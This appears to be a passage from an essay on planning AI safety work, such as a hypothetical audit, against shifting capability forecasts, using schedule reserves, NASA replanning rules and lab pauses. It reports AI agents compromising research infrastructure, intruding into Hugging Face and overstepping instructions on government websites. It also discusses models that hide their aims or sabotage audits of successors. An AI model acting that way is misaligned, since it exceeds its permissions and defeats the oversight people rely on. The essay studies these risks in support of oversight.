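The panel's answers also suggest that 0.6 is too low for σ_c. The panel's quartiles of 2039, 2050 and 2065 imply a spread of about 0.9 on the early side and 0.7 on the late side. At 0.9, the audit's chance falls only from 57 to 55 percent, but raising it to 80 percent would require a safety median of about 10 months instead of 12.4.

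### Forecasts that keep moving

The median forecast for when a capability will arrive can shift in one quarter by more time than a year of safety work would gain. In spring 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than give up, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had barely changed and that they felt somewhat more confident.

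Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues sharply shortened their forecasts, mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. They took this to mean that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the chance of reaching that pace by November had been less than 4 percent even in their most aggressive model-based forecast. Kokotajlo, who expected the superhuman AI researcher soonest, had previously given it only even odds of arriving before 2029.

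If a revision like this moved the audit's capability median from 24 months to 12, the chance of being ready first would drop from 57 percent to 24 percent, even though the team's own work had not changed.

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated how fast AI would advance. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all expected slower progress. Todd had predicted that AI would score 97 percent on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, in 2030, but it reached 94 percent by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September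 2026, though formally validating the result could take several years.

Something similar happened during the expert panel's survey. The panel expected that by the end of 2026, AI could complete software tasks that take a human expert 3 to 4 hours, with 80 percent success. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model three days before the survey closed.

Forecasts can also overestimate the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the measurable predictions in *AI 2027*, their scenario of very rapid progress, with what happened in 2025. They found that progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and later raised that figure to roughly 75 percent. Todd found that company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and that events they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. If OpenAI's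 target slipped in the same proportion, its automated researcher would arrive between March 2028 and September 2030, though Todd's rule may not hold over periods that long.

Todd's results are a reason to move a slow forecast earlier, but they cover only 18 months of unusually fast progress, so a wider range is easier to defend than a precise correction. Sarma and colleagues recommend treating forecasts as scenarios to prepare for instead of single dates to optimize around, and deciding in advance which observations would force a rethink. One of their suggested triggers is AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. Anthropic has estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad prompt, with human supervision. Anthropic's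 measure differs from the one in the trigger, but on a similar measure the trigger could be only months away.

### Working backward from an early date

A plan to be ready on the median capability date leaves about half the risk uncovered, even if the team keeps to its schedule, because the capability has an even chance of arriving sooner. In the invented example, the audit must be ready by month 14.5 to cover 80 percent of the risk and by month 11.1 to cover 90 percent. Month 11.1 is earlier than the team's original estimate.

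An early attempt to plan around this problem dates from 2021 and used made-up numbers. It started from a 10 percent chance that transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution, would arrive by 2036, and a 50 percent chance by 2051. The schedule then ran backward:

- The deadline is the 10 percent date, 2036.
- Turning an idea into a working solution takes five years, so the idea has to exist by 2031.
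- Projects run late, so the plan halves the ten years that remain and aims for 2026.

A median that seemed 30 years away had become a five-year deadline.

Halving the time means expecting a slip of 100 percent, not far above the 78 percent average that Dubos and colleagues found at readiness level 4. The schedule offers less than the 90 percent protection implied by its 10 percent deadline, because it treats the padded safety date as certain. Its two capability dates imply a σ_c of about 0.54. If the padded 15 years is instead a median with a spread of 0.5, safety comes first 83 percent of the time.

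People who discussed the schedule objected that a solution devised in 2026 probably wouldn't suit the systems of 2050, so nobody would trust it without further work. The objection is fair if 2026 is treated as the finish, but it is a weaker argument against starting early, since a team that already has a theory has more time to adapt it as models change, and the capability might come in 2036 after all.

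Another objection was that alignment research is much harder while models are weak, so a good plan should include tests on more capable systems, even if those systems arrive after the notional deadline. The invented audit has this problem too, because its milestone requires a test on the new model. If a convincing test requires a model that can hide its aims, and no such model exists before the capability date, the audit can't be ready by then. The team can partly avoid this by training weaker models to conceal planted faults, though the results may not carry over to the new model.

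A third objection was that people starting their careers might contribute more by spending years on training, even if that meant giving up on the cases in which AI arrives early. This objection still has some force, but it is weaker because junior researchers can do some useful work within five years and may learn almost as much from working on a short plan as from studying.

The schedule's due date has arrived, and nobody has a general solution to alignment. Its early date of 2036 is also well after the dates Lifland and colleagues now consider likely. If the audit team followed the same steps, it would start from the 10 percent date of 11.1 months, subtract perhaps two months to put the method into use, and halve the rest. That leaves about four and a half months for work the team estimates will take 12. No reserve can close that gap, so the company would have to build a smaller audit first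 or arrange for a later capability date.

### When AI speeds up both kinds of work

AI systems now do part of the research that produces their successors, and they can also help with safety work. Their effect on the race depends on how much of each kind of work they speed up. If a share *f* of the work runs *k* times faster and the rest doesn't change,

new time = old time × (1 − *f* + *f* ÷ *k*)

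Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. The slow part soon dominates, however fast the rest becomes.

Suppose AI speeds up half of the safety work and four fifths of the capability work fourfold. The audit's 21 months become 21 × (0.5 + 0.125), or 13.1 months. The capability's 24 months become 24 × (0.2 + 0.2), or 9.6 months. Both dates are earlier, but the capability now has the earlier median, and the chance that the audit is ready first falls from 57 to 34 percent. At a correlation of 0.5, it falls to 29 percent.

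Faster AI makes the audit less likely to be ready first if the automated shares of the work stay the same. Even if AI did its part instantly, people would still need 10.5 months for the audit and 4.8 for the capability work, and the audit would be ready first only 16 percent of the time. Automating a larger share of the safety work helps much more, as the table shows for a capability median of 9.6 months.

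| Share of safety work that runs four times faster | Safety median | Chance that safety comes first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0 months | 16% |
| 50% | 13.1 months | 34% |
| 72% | 9.6 months | 50% |
| 80% | 8.4 months | 57% |
| 100% | 5.3 months | 78% |

With equal shares, the chance returns to the original 57 percent. The gap between the medians is then 1.2 months instead of three, so fixed delays matter more. A release committee that takes a month to meet would use up most of that gap.

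A planner also has to check whether the capability forecast already includes the acceleration from AI assistance. Lifland and colleagues model the effect of automation on AI progress in some of their forecasts, so shortening those dates again would count it twice. The audit's 21 months comes from spacecraft programs that had no AI assistance. If the 24-month capability forecast already allowed for it, the team should shorten only the audit, to 13.1 months, and the chance of being ready first would rise to 78 percent. With the same assumption about safety work, the chance can therefore be 34 or 78 percent, depending on whether the capability forecast already includes AI assistance.

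### Which tasks AI speeds up

Company data show large differences between tasks. In November, OpenAI published a second report on its own research, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), this time with the subtitle *The jagged frontier*. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company estimated how often its agents completed research tasks without anyone stepping in:

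| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so some of the improvement may come from choosing those tasks better. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded in 79 percent of attempts to check training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

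The September report breaks down agent use by stage of research. Use grew in every category between January and August, including technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning remained a tiny share of what the agents wrote. Researchers asked fewer questions in a main internal support channel, and one team stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting. People still stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks.

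Judgment seems to be one of those bottlenecks for now. Researchers interviewed for the November report complained about the agents' research judgment and about "AI slop", and they said people had come up with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. They also said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights about the early stage of training for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last.

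These figures measure success at tasks, not how much sooner a whole project finishes. METR's assessment of Anthropic comes closer to measuring project speed. It found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined benchmark tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the change. But the assessment wasn't a controlled experiment, Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative, and research with less clear goals may not have sped up as much.

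The invented example assumes that capability work speeds up by a factor of 2.5, more than the factor of 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI so far. Even with the lower factor, the audit's chance of being ready first would fall from 57 to 31 percent if the speedup applied to capability work from now on and safety work gained nothing.

For the audit, the half share is only a guess. Agents could probably write many of the scenarios and run most of the records search, since both resemble the monitoring work they already do well. They may help less with the interpretability tool, where progress depends on choosing a good idea. They can't shorten the wait for the new model unless the training team also speeds up. The team should estimate a separate share for each part of the plan.

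### Whether safety work could gain more

The example gives capability work the larger share, but safety work could get it instead. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher, so both kinds of work can use each advance in automation. Some safety tasks also suit AI unusually well because a program can score the result. The clearest case so far is Anthropic's automated red-teaming, which did in a day or two what took human contests weeks or months.

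Computing power might also favor safety. OpenAI expects it to become a tighter limit on research as other bottlenecks ease. Agents can write a training program in an afternoon, but they can't make the training run itself use fewer chips without a new idea. Safety experiments that run on existing models may need much less computing, in which case faster researchers would bring more of the benefit to safety. (OpenAI's former Superalignment team complained of too little computing, so this can't be true of all safety work.)

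Computing that a company takes away from its strongest models can go to its other models, as OpenAI's restrictions in the summer of 2026 showed. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. Until August 6, most of the computing for reinforcement learning on its Astra-class models, its most advanced at the time, went to tests of safety and security improvements. On August 7, the company added new restrictions because Astra might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, computing for Astra-class work fell by another 59.2 percent, but an increase for other models offset about 85 percent of that decline.

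So the first restriction moved computing toward safety work, at least for a while, and the second mostly moved it to other models. A slowdown gives the safety team more time, but it may not give the team more computing unless the company decides in advance where the spare capacity will go.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't expect AI to automatically speed up safety research more than capability research. OpenAI writes that it "cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace" and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. Anthropic warns that automated research could accelerate progress faster than safety measures or governance can keep up, so it is working on a proposal about the pace of development. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist has called for a voluntary slowdown by AI companies and mandatory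 safety rules. These are opinions, but from people who could benefit from saying the opposite. Nobody seems to have published separate measurements of how much AI speeds up safety and capability research.

If safety falls behind capability, the most likely reason is that safety work is harder to check. When OpenAI released a large set of AI-written mathematical results in October 2026, it withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Mathematicians agree on rules for finding such errors, and a computer can apply many of them. Alignment researchers have no comparable way to confirm that a model is safe, so agents could produce audit methods much faster than people could find out which ones work.

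The team could ask AI systems to do the checking as well, but then it would have to trust them. A model that can hide its aims might overlook faults in an audit of its successor, or deliberately leave them in. Before handing over that work, the company would need good evidence that those systems weren't hiding anything, which is what it is building the audit to provide.

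## Holding, spending and replacing the reserve

Both dates keep changing once work starts. The audit team loses weeks to failed experiments, and a new forecast can bring the capability date forward by a year. So the company needs rules for who may spend the reserve, what they may spend it on, and how late the work can run before someone must make a new plan. NASA has such rules, and an AI company could copy most of them.

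### Who may spend it

On NASA's model, the lead of the hypothetical audit controls the time up to month 14.5, and the company's leadership holds the rest, up to the promised date of month 16.7. The reserve should cover delays in the planned work, such as a failed experiment, a late model or a round of repairs, but not changes to the plan. If a manager adds a fourth part to the audit, or lends two of its researchers to a product team, that manager should openly move the date instead of using the reserve. Otherwise the team may have no reserve left when it meets its first real problem, and people reading the records will blame the research for a delay that management chose. Logging the cause and length of each withdrawal would prevent this and give the next project a base rate.

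Spare months are also of little use if the company can take the staff away. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for its Roadmap goals. Such a commitment would protect a reserve better than moving the milestone to a later date.

### When to redo the plan

NASA has two thresholds for projects that outgrow their baselines, according to GAO:

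| Trigger | What follows |
|---|---|
| A major milestone is likely to be at least 6 months late, or development cost is likely to grow by at least 15% | NASA revises the plan, keeps the baseline and reports to one committee in each house of Congress |
| Development cost grows by at least 30%, or a senior official thinks other events justify it | NASA sets a new baseline. If growth exceeds 30%, Congress must also reauthorize the project, or its spending has to stop after a set time |

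Two features are worth copying. NASA has to report when a delay becomes likely, before it misses the date, and the report goes to people outside the agency who control its money. The nearest equivalents at an AI company are probably the board and any outside evaluator with the right to publish.

The six-month figure needs adjusting because it is half of the audit team's original estimate. NASA's percentages fit better if the company applies them to time. Fifteen percent of the 16.7-month commitment is two and a half months, so leadership would report to the board once the forecast finish passed month 19.2. At 30 percent, or month 21.7, the project would need a new baseline and fresh approval. Under the team's triangular distribution, the chances of passing these two points are 13 and 3 percent, respectively. But if the audit slipped as much as the average NASA program at readiness level 4,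 it would finish in month 21.4, well past the first threshold and almost at the second.

A safety plan also needs a trigger for replanning that NASA's rules lack. A new capability forecast can more than halve the audit's chance of being ready before the capability, even if the audit's schedule hasn't changed. The company could require a new plan whenever that chance drops by, say, ten percentage points.

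### Work that fills the time

The standard objection to reserves is that people use them up. The historian C. Northcote Parkinson wrote in 1955 that work expands to fill the time available for it, and a team that knows it has until month 16.7 may not hurry in month 5. The students who finished most of their projects on the day of the deadline fit this pattern, but NASA's IMAP probe launched three months ahead of its committed date.

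Padding does the most damage when every stage has its own. Suppose the audit consists of four equal stages, one after another, and each lead asks for a date they have a 90 percent chance of meeting. The plan then runs to month 19.8, although the work takes 15 months on average. If nobody hands over work before the agreed date, the audit can't finish earlier than planned, and a stage that overruns can still delay it.

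In the 1990s, the management writer Eliyahu Goldratt proposed a remedy called critical chain. The planner finds the longest sequence of dependent tasks, allowing for people needed on more than one task, and gives each task a date it has only an even chance of meeting. The planner then puts part of the time this removes from the task estimates, commonly half, into a single shared buffer at the end. Side tasks get small buffers where they join the chain. People are not punished for missing a task date, and they start each task as soon as the previous one is done.

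For the audit, even-chance dates add up to 14.5 months. Cutting the padding removes 5.2 months, and half of that goes into the buffer:

| Plan | Promised date | Chance of meeting it, if stages vary independently | Chance, if they all run late together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding in every stage, all of it used | 19.8 months | 66% | 90% |
| One shared buffer | 17.1 months | 90% | 74% |

The 66 percent figure is based on the assumption that a later stage can't make up for an earlier delay. The shared buffer is shorter, and it is safer if the stages are independent but less safe if one cause, such as a shortage of computing power, slows them all at once.

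Managers then compare the share of the buffer used with the share of the chain finished. If the audit team has used two of its 2.6 buffer months by the halfway point, about three quarters of the buffer is gone with half the work still to do, and leadership should step in.

There is little good evidence that critical chain works. Most of it seems to be accounts of companies that finished sooner after adopting the method, often from consultants who teach it. Failed adoptions rarely get written up, and companies that adopt the method tend to change other things too, such as how many projects each person works on. The gain from pooling is simple arithmetic, but studies still need to test whether people really give up their private padding, and whether they keep doing so after a manager criticizes them for missing a date they had only an even chance of meeting.

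The method also suits only the audit's known tasks, such as the scenarios. For the interpretability tool, a date for deciding whether to switch approaches would probably be more useful than a buffer.

### Starting before the need is certain

All of this assumes the schedule has room for a reserve. If the company plans a release in month 15 but the record of past milestones suggests the work will finish in month 21, the team needs a substitute for the reserve, and the simplest is to start early.

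Developers may not yet know whether the work is needed. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, call this an "evidence dilemma" because developers have to prepare for severe harms before they have clear evidence of the capabilities that would cause them. Google DeepMind's approach, as the paper describes it, is to work now on risks from capabilities that researchers can foresee and to defer more speculative ones. Waiting helps because the worry may prove unfounded, and because a safeguard is easier to design once people know how the capability arises. But deferring a risk is safe only if capabilities grow without large jumps and safety research speeds up along with them. The paper assumes both.

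The formula for comparing the two dates can be adapted to show how much an early start helps. With the same invented figures (medians of 21 months for the audit and 24 for the capability), the audit has a 57 percent chance of being ready first. Starting six months earlier raises that to 71 percent, and starting a year earlier raises it to 82 percent. If the company thinks it has only an even chance of needing the audit, it can expect half of such early starts to be wasted. Starting early may still be worthwhile, since six months of a small team's time is a small expense compared with a model release.

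An early start can't bring forward the final test, which still has to wait for the new model.

### A smaller measure that is always ready

Shah and colleagues want their safety approach to be "anytime", like an algorithm that has a usable answer whenever someone stops it and a better one if it runs longer. They find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they concentrate on safeguards that developers can quickly add to the way they already build models. Examples are monitors that look for harmful activity, limits on who can use a dangerous capability, and controls on what a model can access.

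Shah and colleagues exclude foundational research that might take many years from their paper's scope, though they think it could bring greater safety benefits. They also accept that many of their plans would no longer be appropriate if a different way of building AI replaced the current one.

For the invented audit, the anytime version would be a small audit with only the scenarios and the records search. Suppose the full audit catches 90 percent of faults and has a 17 percent chance of being ready by month 15. A company that builds only the full audit then has a 15 percent chance of catching a fault in the new model before release. Now suppose the team first builds a small audit that catches half of all faults. This takes time, so the full audit's chance of being ready falls to 10 percent, but there is an 85 percent chance that only the small one is ready. The chance of catching a fault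 rises to about 52 percent.

That average doesn't show which faults the small audit would miss. They would include most of the concealed aims, which the audit was built to find. A company that has released two models with the small version may also lose interest in paying for the full one.

### Thresholds below the danger

A company can also keep a reserve measured in capability, which is the gap between a dangerous ability and a weaker one that should appear first. The company tests for the weaker ability and starts getting the safeguards ready when it appears.

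Anthropic's first scaling policy aimed to leave a sixfold buffer in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms. The company dropped the number in October 2024, saying in the policy's change log that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the precise buffer a developer needs.

Some invented growth rates show how little time such a buffer can provide. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a sixfold buffer lasts a little over nine months. But a company that tests after every fourfold increase, as Anthropic did, could just miss the warning sign in one test and find it only in the next. By then, compute could grow only another 1.5 times before the buffer ran out. That would take about two months, or one if progress were twice as fast, and the audit team needs nine months even on its most optimistic estimate.

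Barnett and Thiergart describe how the approach can fail even with frequent tests:

- The gap between the warning sign and the danger may be smaller than anyone expected.
- Both abilities may appear together, because a third factor causes both.
- A breakthrough in training or in ways of using a model may skip the expected sequence.
- Testers may not draw out the warning sign although the model has the ability.

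When the risk is misuse, a company that finds a dangerous ability late can still decline to release the model. But a misaligned model could do harm during training or internal use, so a test after training may come too late.

Thresholds also give companies a reason not to acknowledge crossing them. Williams and Freund note this incentive in Anthropic's old policy, which required very costly safeguards, or even a pause, when a model reached one of its higher thresholds.

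One answer is to act when a model may have crossed a threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development, not just before release, once a model reaches a "Critical" level. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out this level of hacking ability in Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded by pausing internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements and slowing Astra's development. This is a better rule than waiting for a confirmed crossing, but how well it works depends on who applies it. Under the framework, OpenAI's leaders can reject the recommendations of its internal safety group, although a board committee oversees their decisions.

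### Delaying the capability

The remaining substitute is to move the deadline. In the invented example, a six-month pause in capability work does exactly as much for the audit as a six-month head start, raising its chance from 57 to 71 percent, provided that safety work continues at full speed. A pause of about 11 months would raise it to 80 percent. (The earlier figure of more than 16 months came from moving the median while keeping the spread in proportion, which delays early arrivals by less than late ones. A fixed pause delays them all equally.)

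Anthropic once made a stronger commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which required the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. For a planner, this was an unlimited reserve of time, because the pause would last until the safeguards were ready.

Anthropic's promise had an exception in a footnote. At first it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor on course to cause an imminent catastrophe. The second version widened the exception so that Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then press the US government to act. The reserve could therefore disappear when a rival was close.

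Anthropic removed the pause commitment on February 24, 2026. Its new policy describes a collective action problem: if one developer stops to build safeguards while others continue without them, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" (Fortune, 2026).

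Anthropic still makes two narrower promises. It will delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors can make strong safety arguments and it can't yet match those arguments. The policy has no such promise for a close race against a less careful rival, which is the situation the company is worried about.

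Williams and Freund report critics' complaint that Anthropic had let people believe the commitment was binding, and they share some of the concern. They think that under the commitment, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have damaged Anthropic's reputation more, and that an actual pause would have been a credible signal that the risks were serious. A published report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies a release would not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

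Their overall view still became more positive as they studied the policy. They had thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause, and the exception had made the promise conditional from the start. They prefer that Anthropic dropped the promise and explained why, rather than keeping its word and falling behind, or keeping the promise and using the exception. They value the new Roadmap and Risk Reports, but argue that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should, by its own logic, push harder for regulation.

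The case for honesty seems right, because a planner who had counted on a pause that was never going to happen is better off knowing. But a Risk Report doesn't give more time to a safety team that is behind schedule.

### Pauses that happened

Six months later, OpenAI paused without having made a comparable promise. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. The company kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, while staff ran smaller ones to gather evidence of alignment. It paused because its agents had intruded into the AI startup Hugging Face and because of the doubts about Astra. The company acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research". New monitoring also used roughly 20 percent as much computing as the work it monitored.

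A pause can stop safety experiments too, because they run on the same machines as the work being paused. OpenAI said it was moving safety and alignment work to its more secure systems first. A safety team would want any pause plan to give its work the same priority.

The next pause came in September, after OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again. OpenAI later said this pause lasted from September 20 to October 1. On September 28 it also delayed a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at finishing tasks. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety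 systems as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

So a leading company can stop for a couple of weeks in a competitive market. But these pauses followed incidents, and OpenAI used them to repair its monitoring and security, not to wait for a research result with an uncertain date. The two training pauses lasted about 25 days in total, which would raise the hypothetical audit's chance of being ready first by about two percentage points. A team that needs six more months can't assume that its company would wait.

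Longer delays probably require several companies to act together. In June 2026 Anthropic said that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development. It argued that a pause by one company would be easier but would mainly change who leads (Reuters, 2026). It also acknowledged that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos (Verdict). In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that the call was genuine and saw "zero chance" of a slowdown.

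That prediction now looks too strong. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower capability gains so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Other major developers backed the call, according to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. Governments were less united, and President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

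Formal rules are still at the proposal stage. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a plan that would require developers to show adequate safeguards before passing each agreed capability limit. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI did not specify the exact limit. Anthropic's proposal on the pace of development, due by January 15, 2027, was still pending in late November. Anthropic says it is working on options for policymakers, particularly for when AI systems are improving themselves.

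### Reserves without control of the release

A sceptic can argue that a reserve protects nothing if the safety team has no power over the release date. If the team promises its audit for month 18 instead of month 12 but the model is released in month 15, the chance that the audit is ready by release is still 55 percent on the team's own distribution. The longer plan may even do harm, because executives who see six months of reserve may believe that somebody has dealt with the risk.

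Defenders of reserves can reply that the calculation changes decisions the team does control. If the team learns early enough that it needs 18 months, it can start three months sooner and have an 80 percent chance of being ready for the same release. It can also build the small audit first, or ask for a second approach to the interpretability tool. A late audit still has some value, since a company can restrict a model after release and use the method on the next one.

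The last point is weaker for the danger this audit is meant to find, which is a model that hides its aims. If such a model can do harm during training or internal use, an audit three months after release may be far too late.

The protection a reserve gives depends on what happens when it runs out. Somebody has to be obliged to act, even if they don't fully control the release date. The invented company could agree now that if the month 12 forecast shows the audit finishing after month 15, only vetted customers will get the model until the audit passes. Most of the release could then go ahead commercially, and the team would have a reason to report bad news early. Williams and Freund suggest a similar safeguard, in which Anthropic would need its board's approval to deploy models above a certain capability level. Either rule has to be in place before the release is close, because by month 14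 everyone involved will know what a delay would cost.
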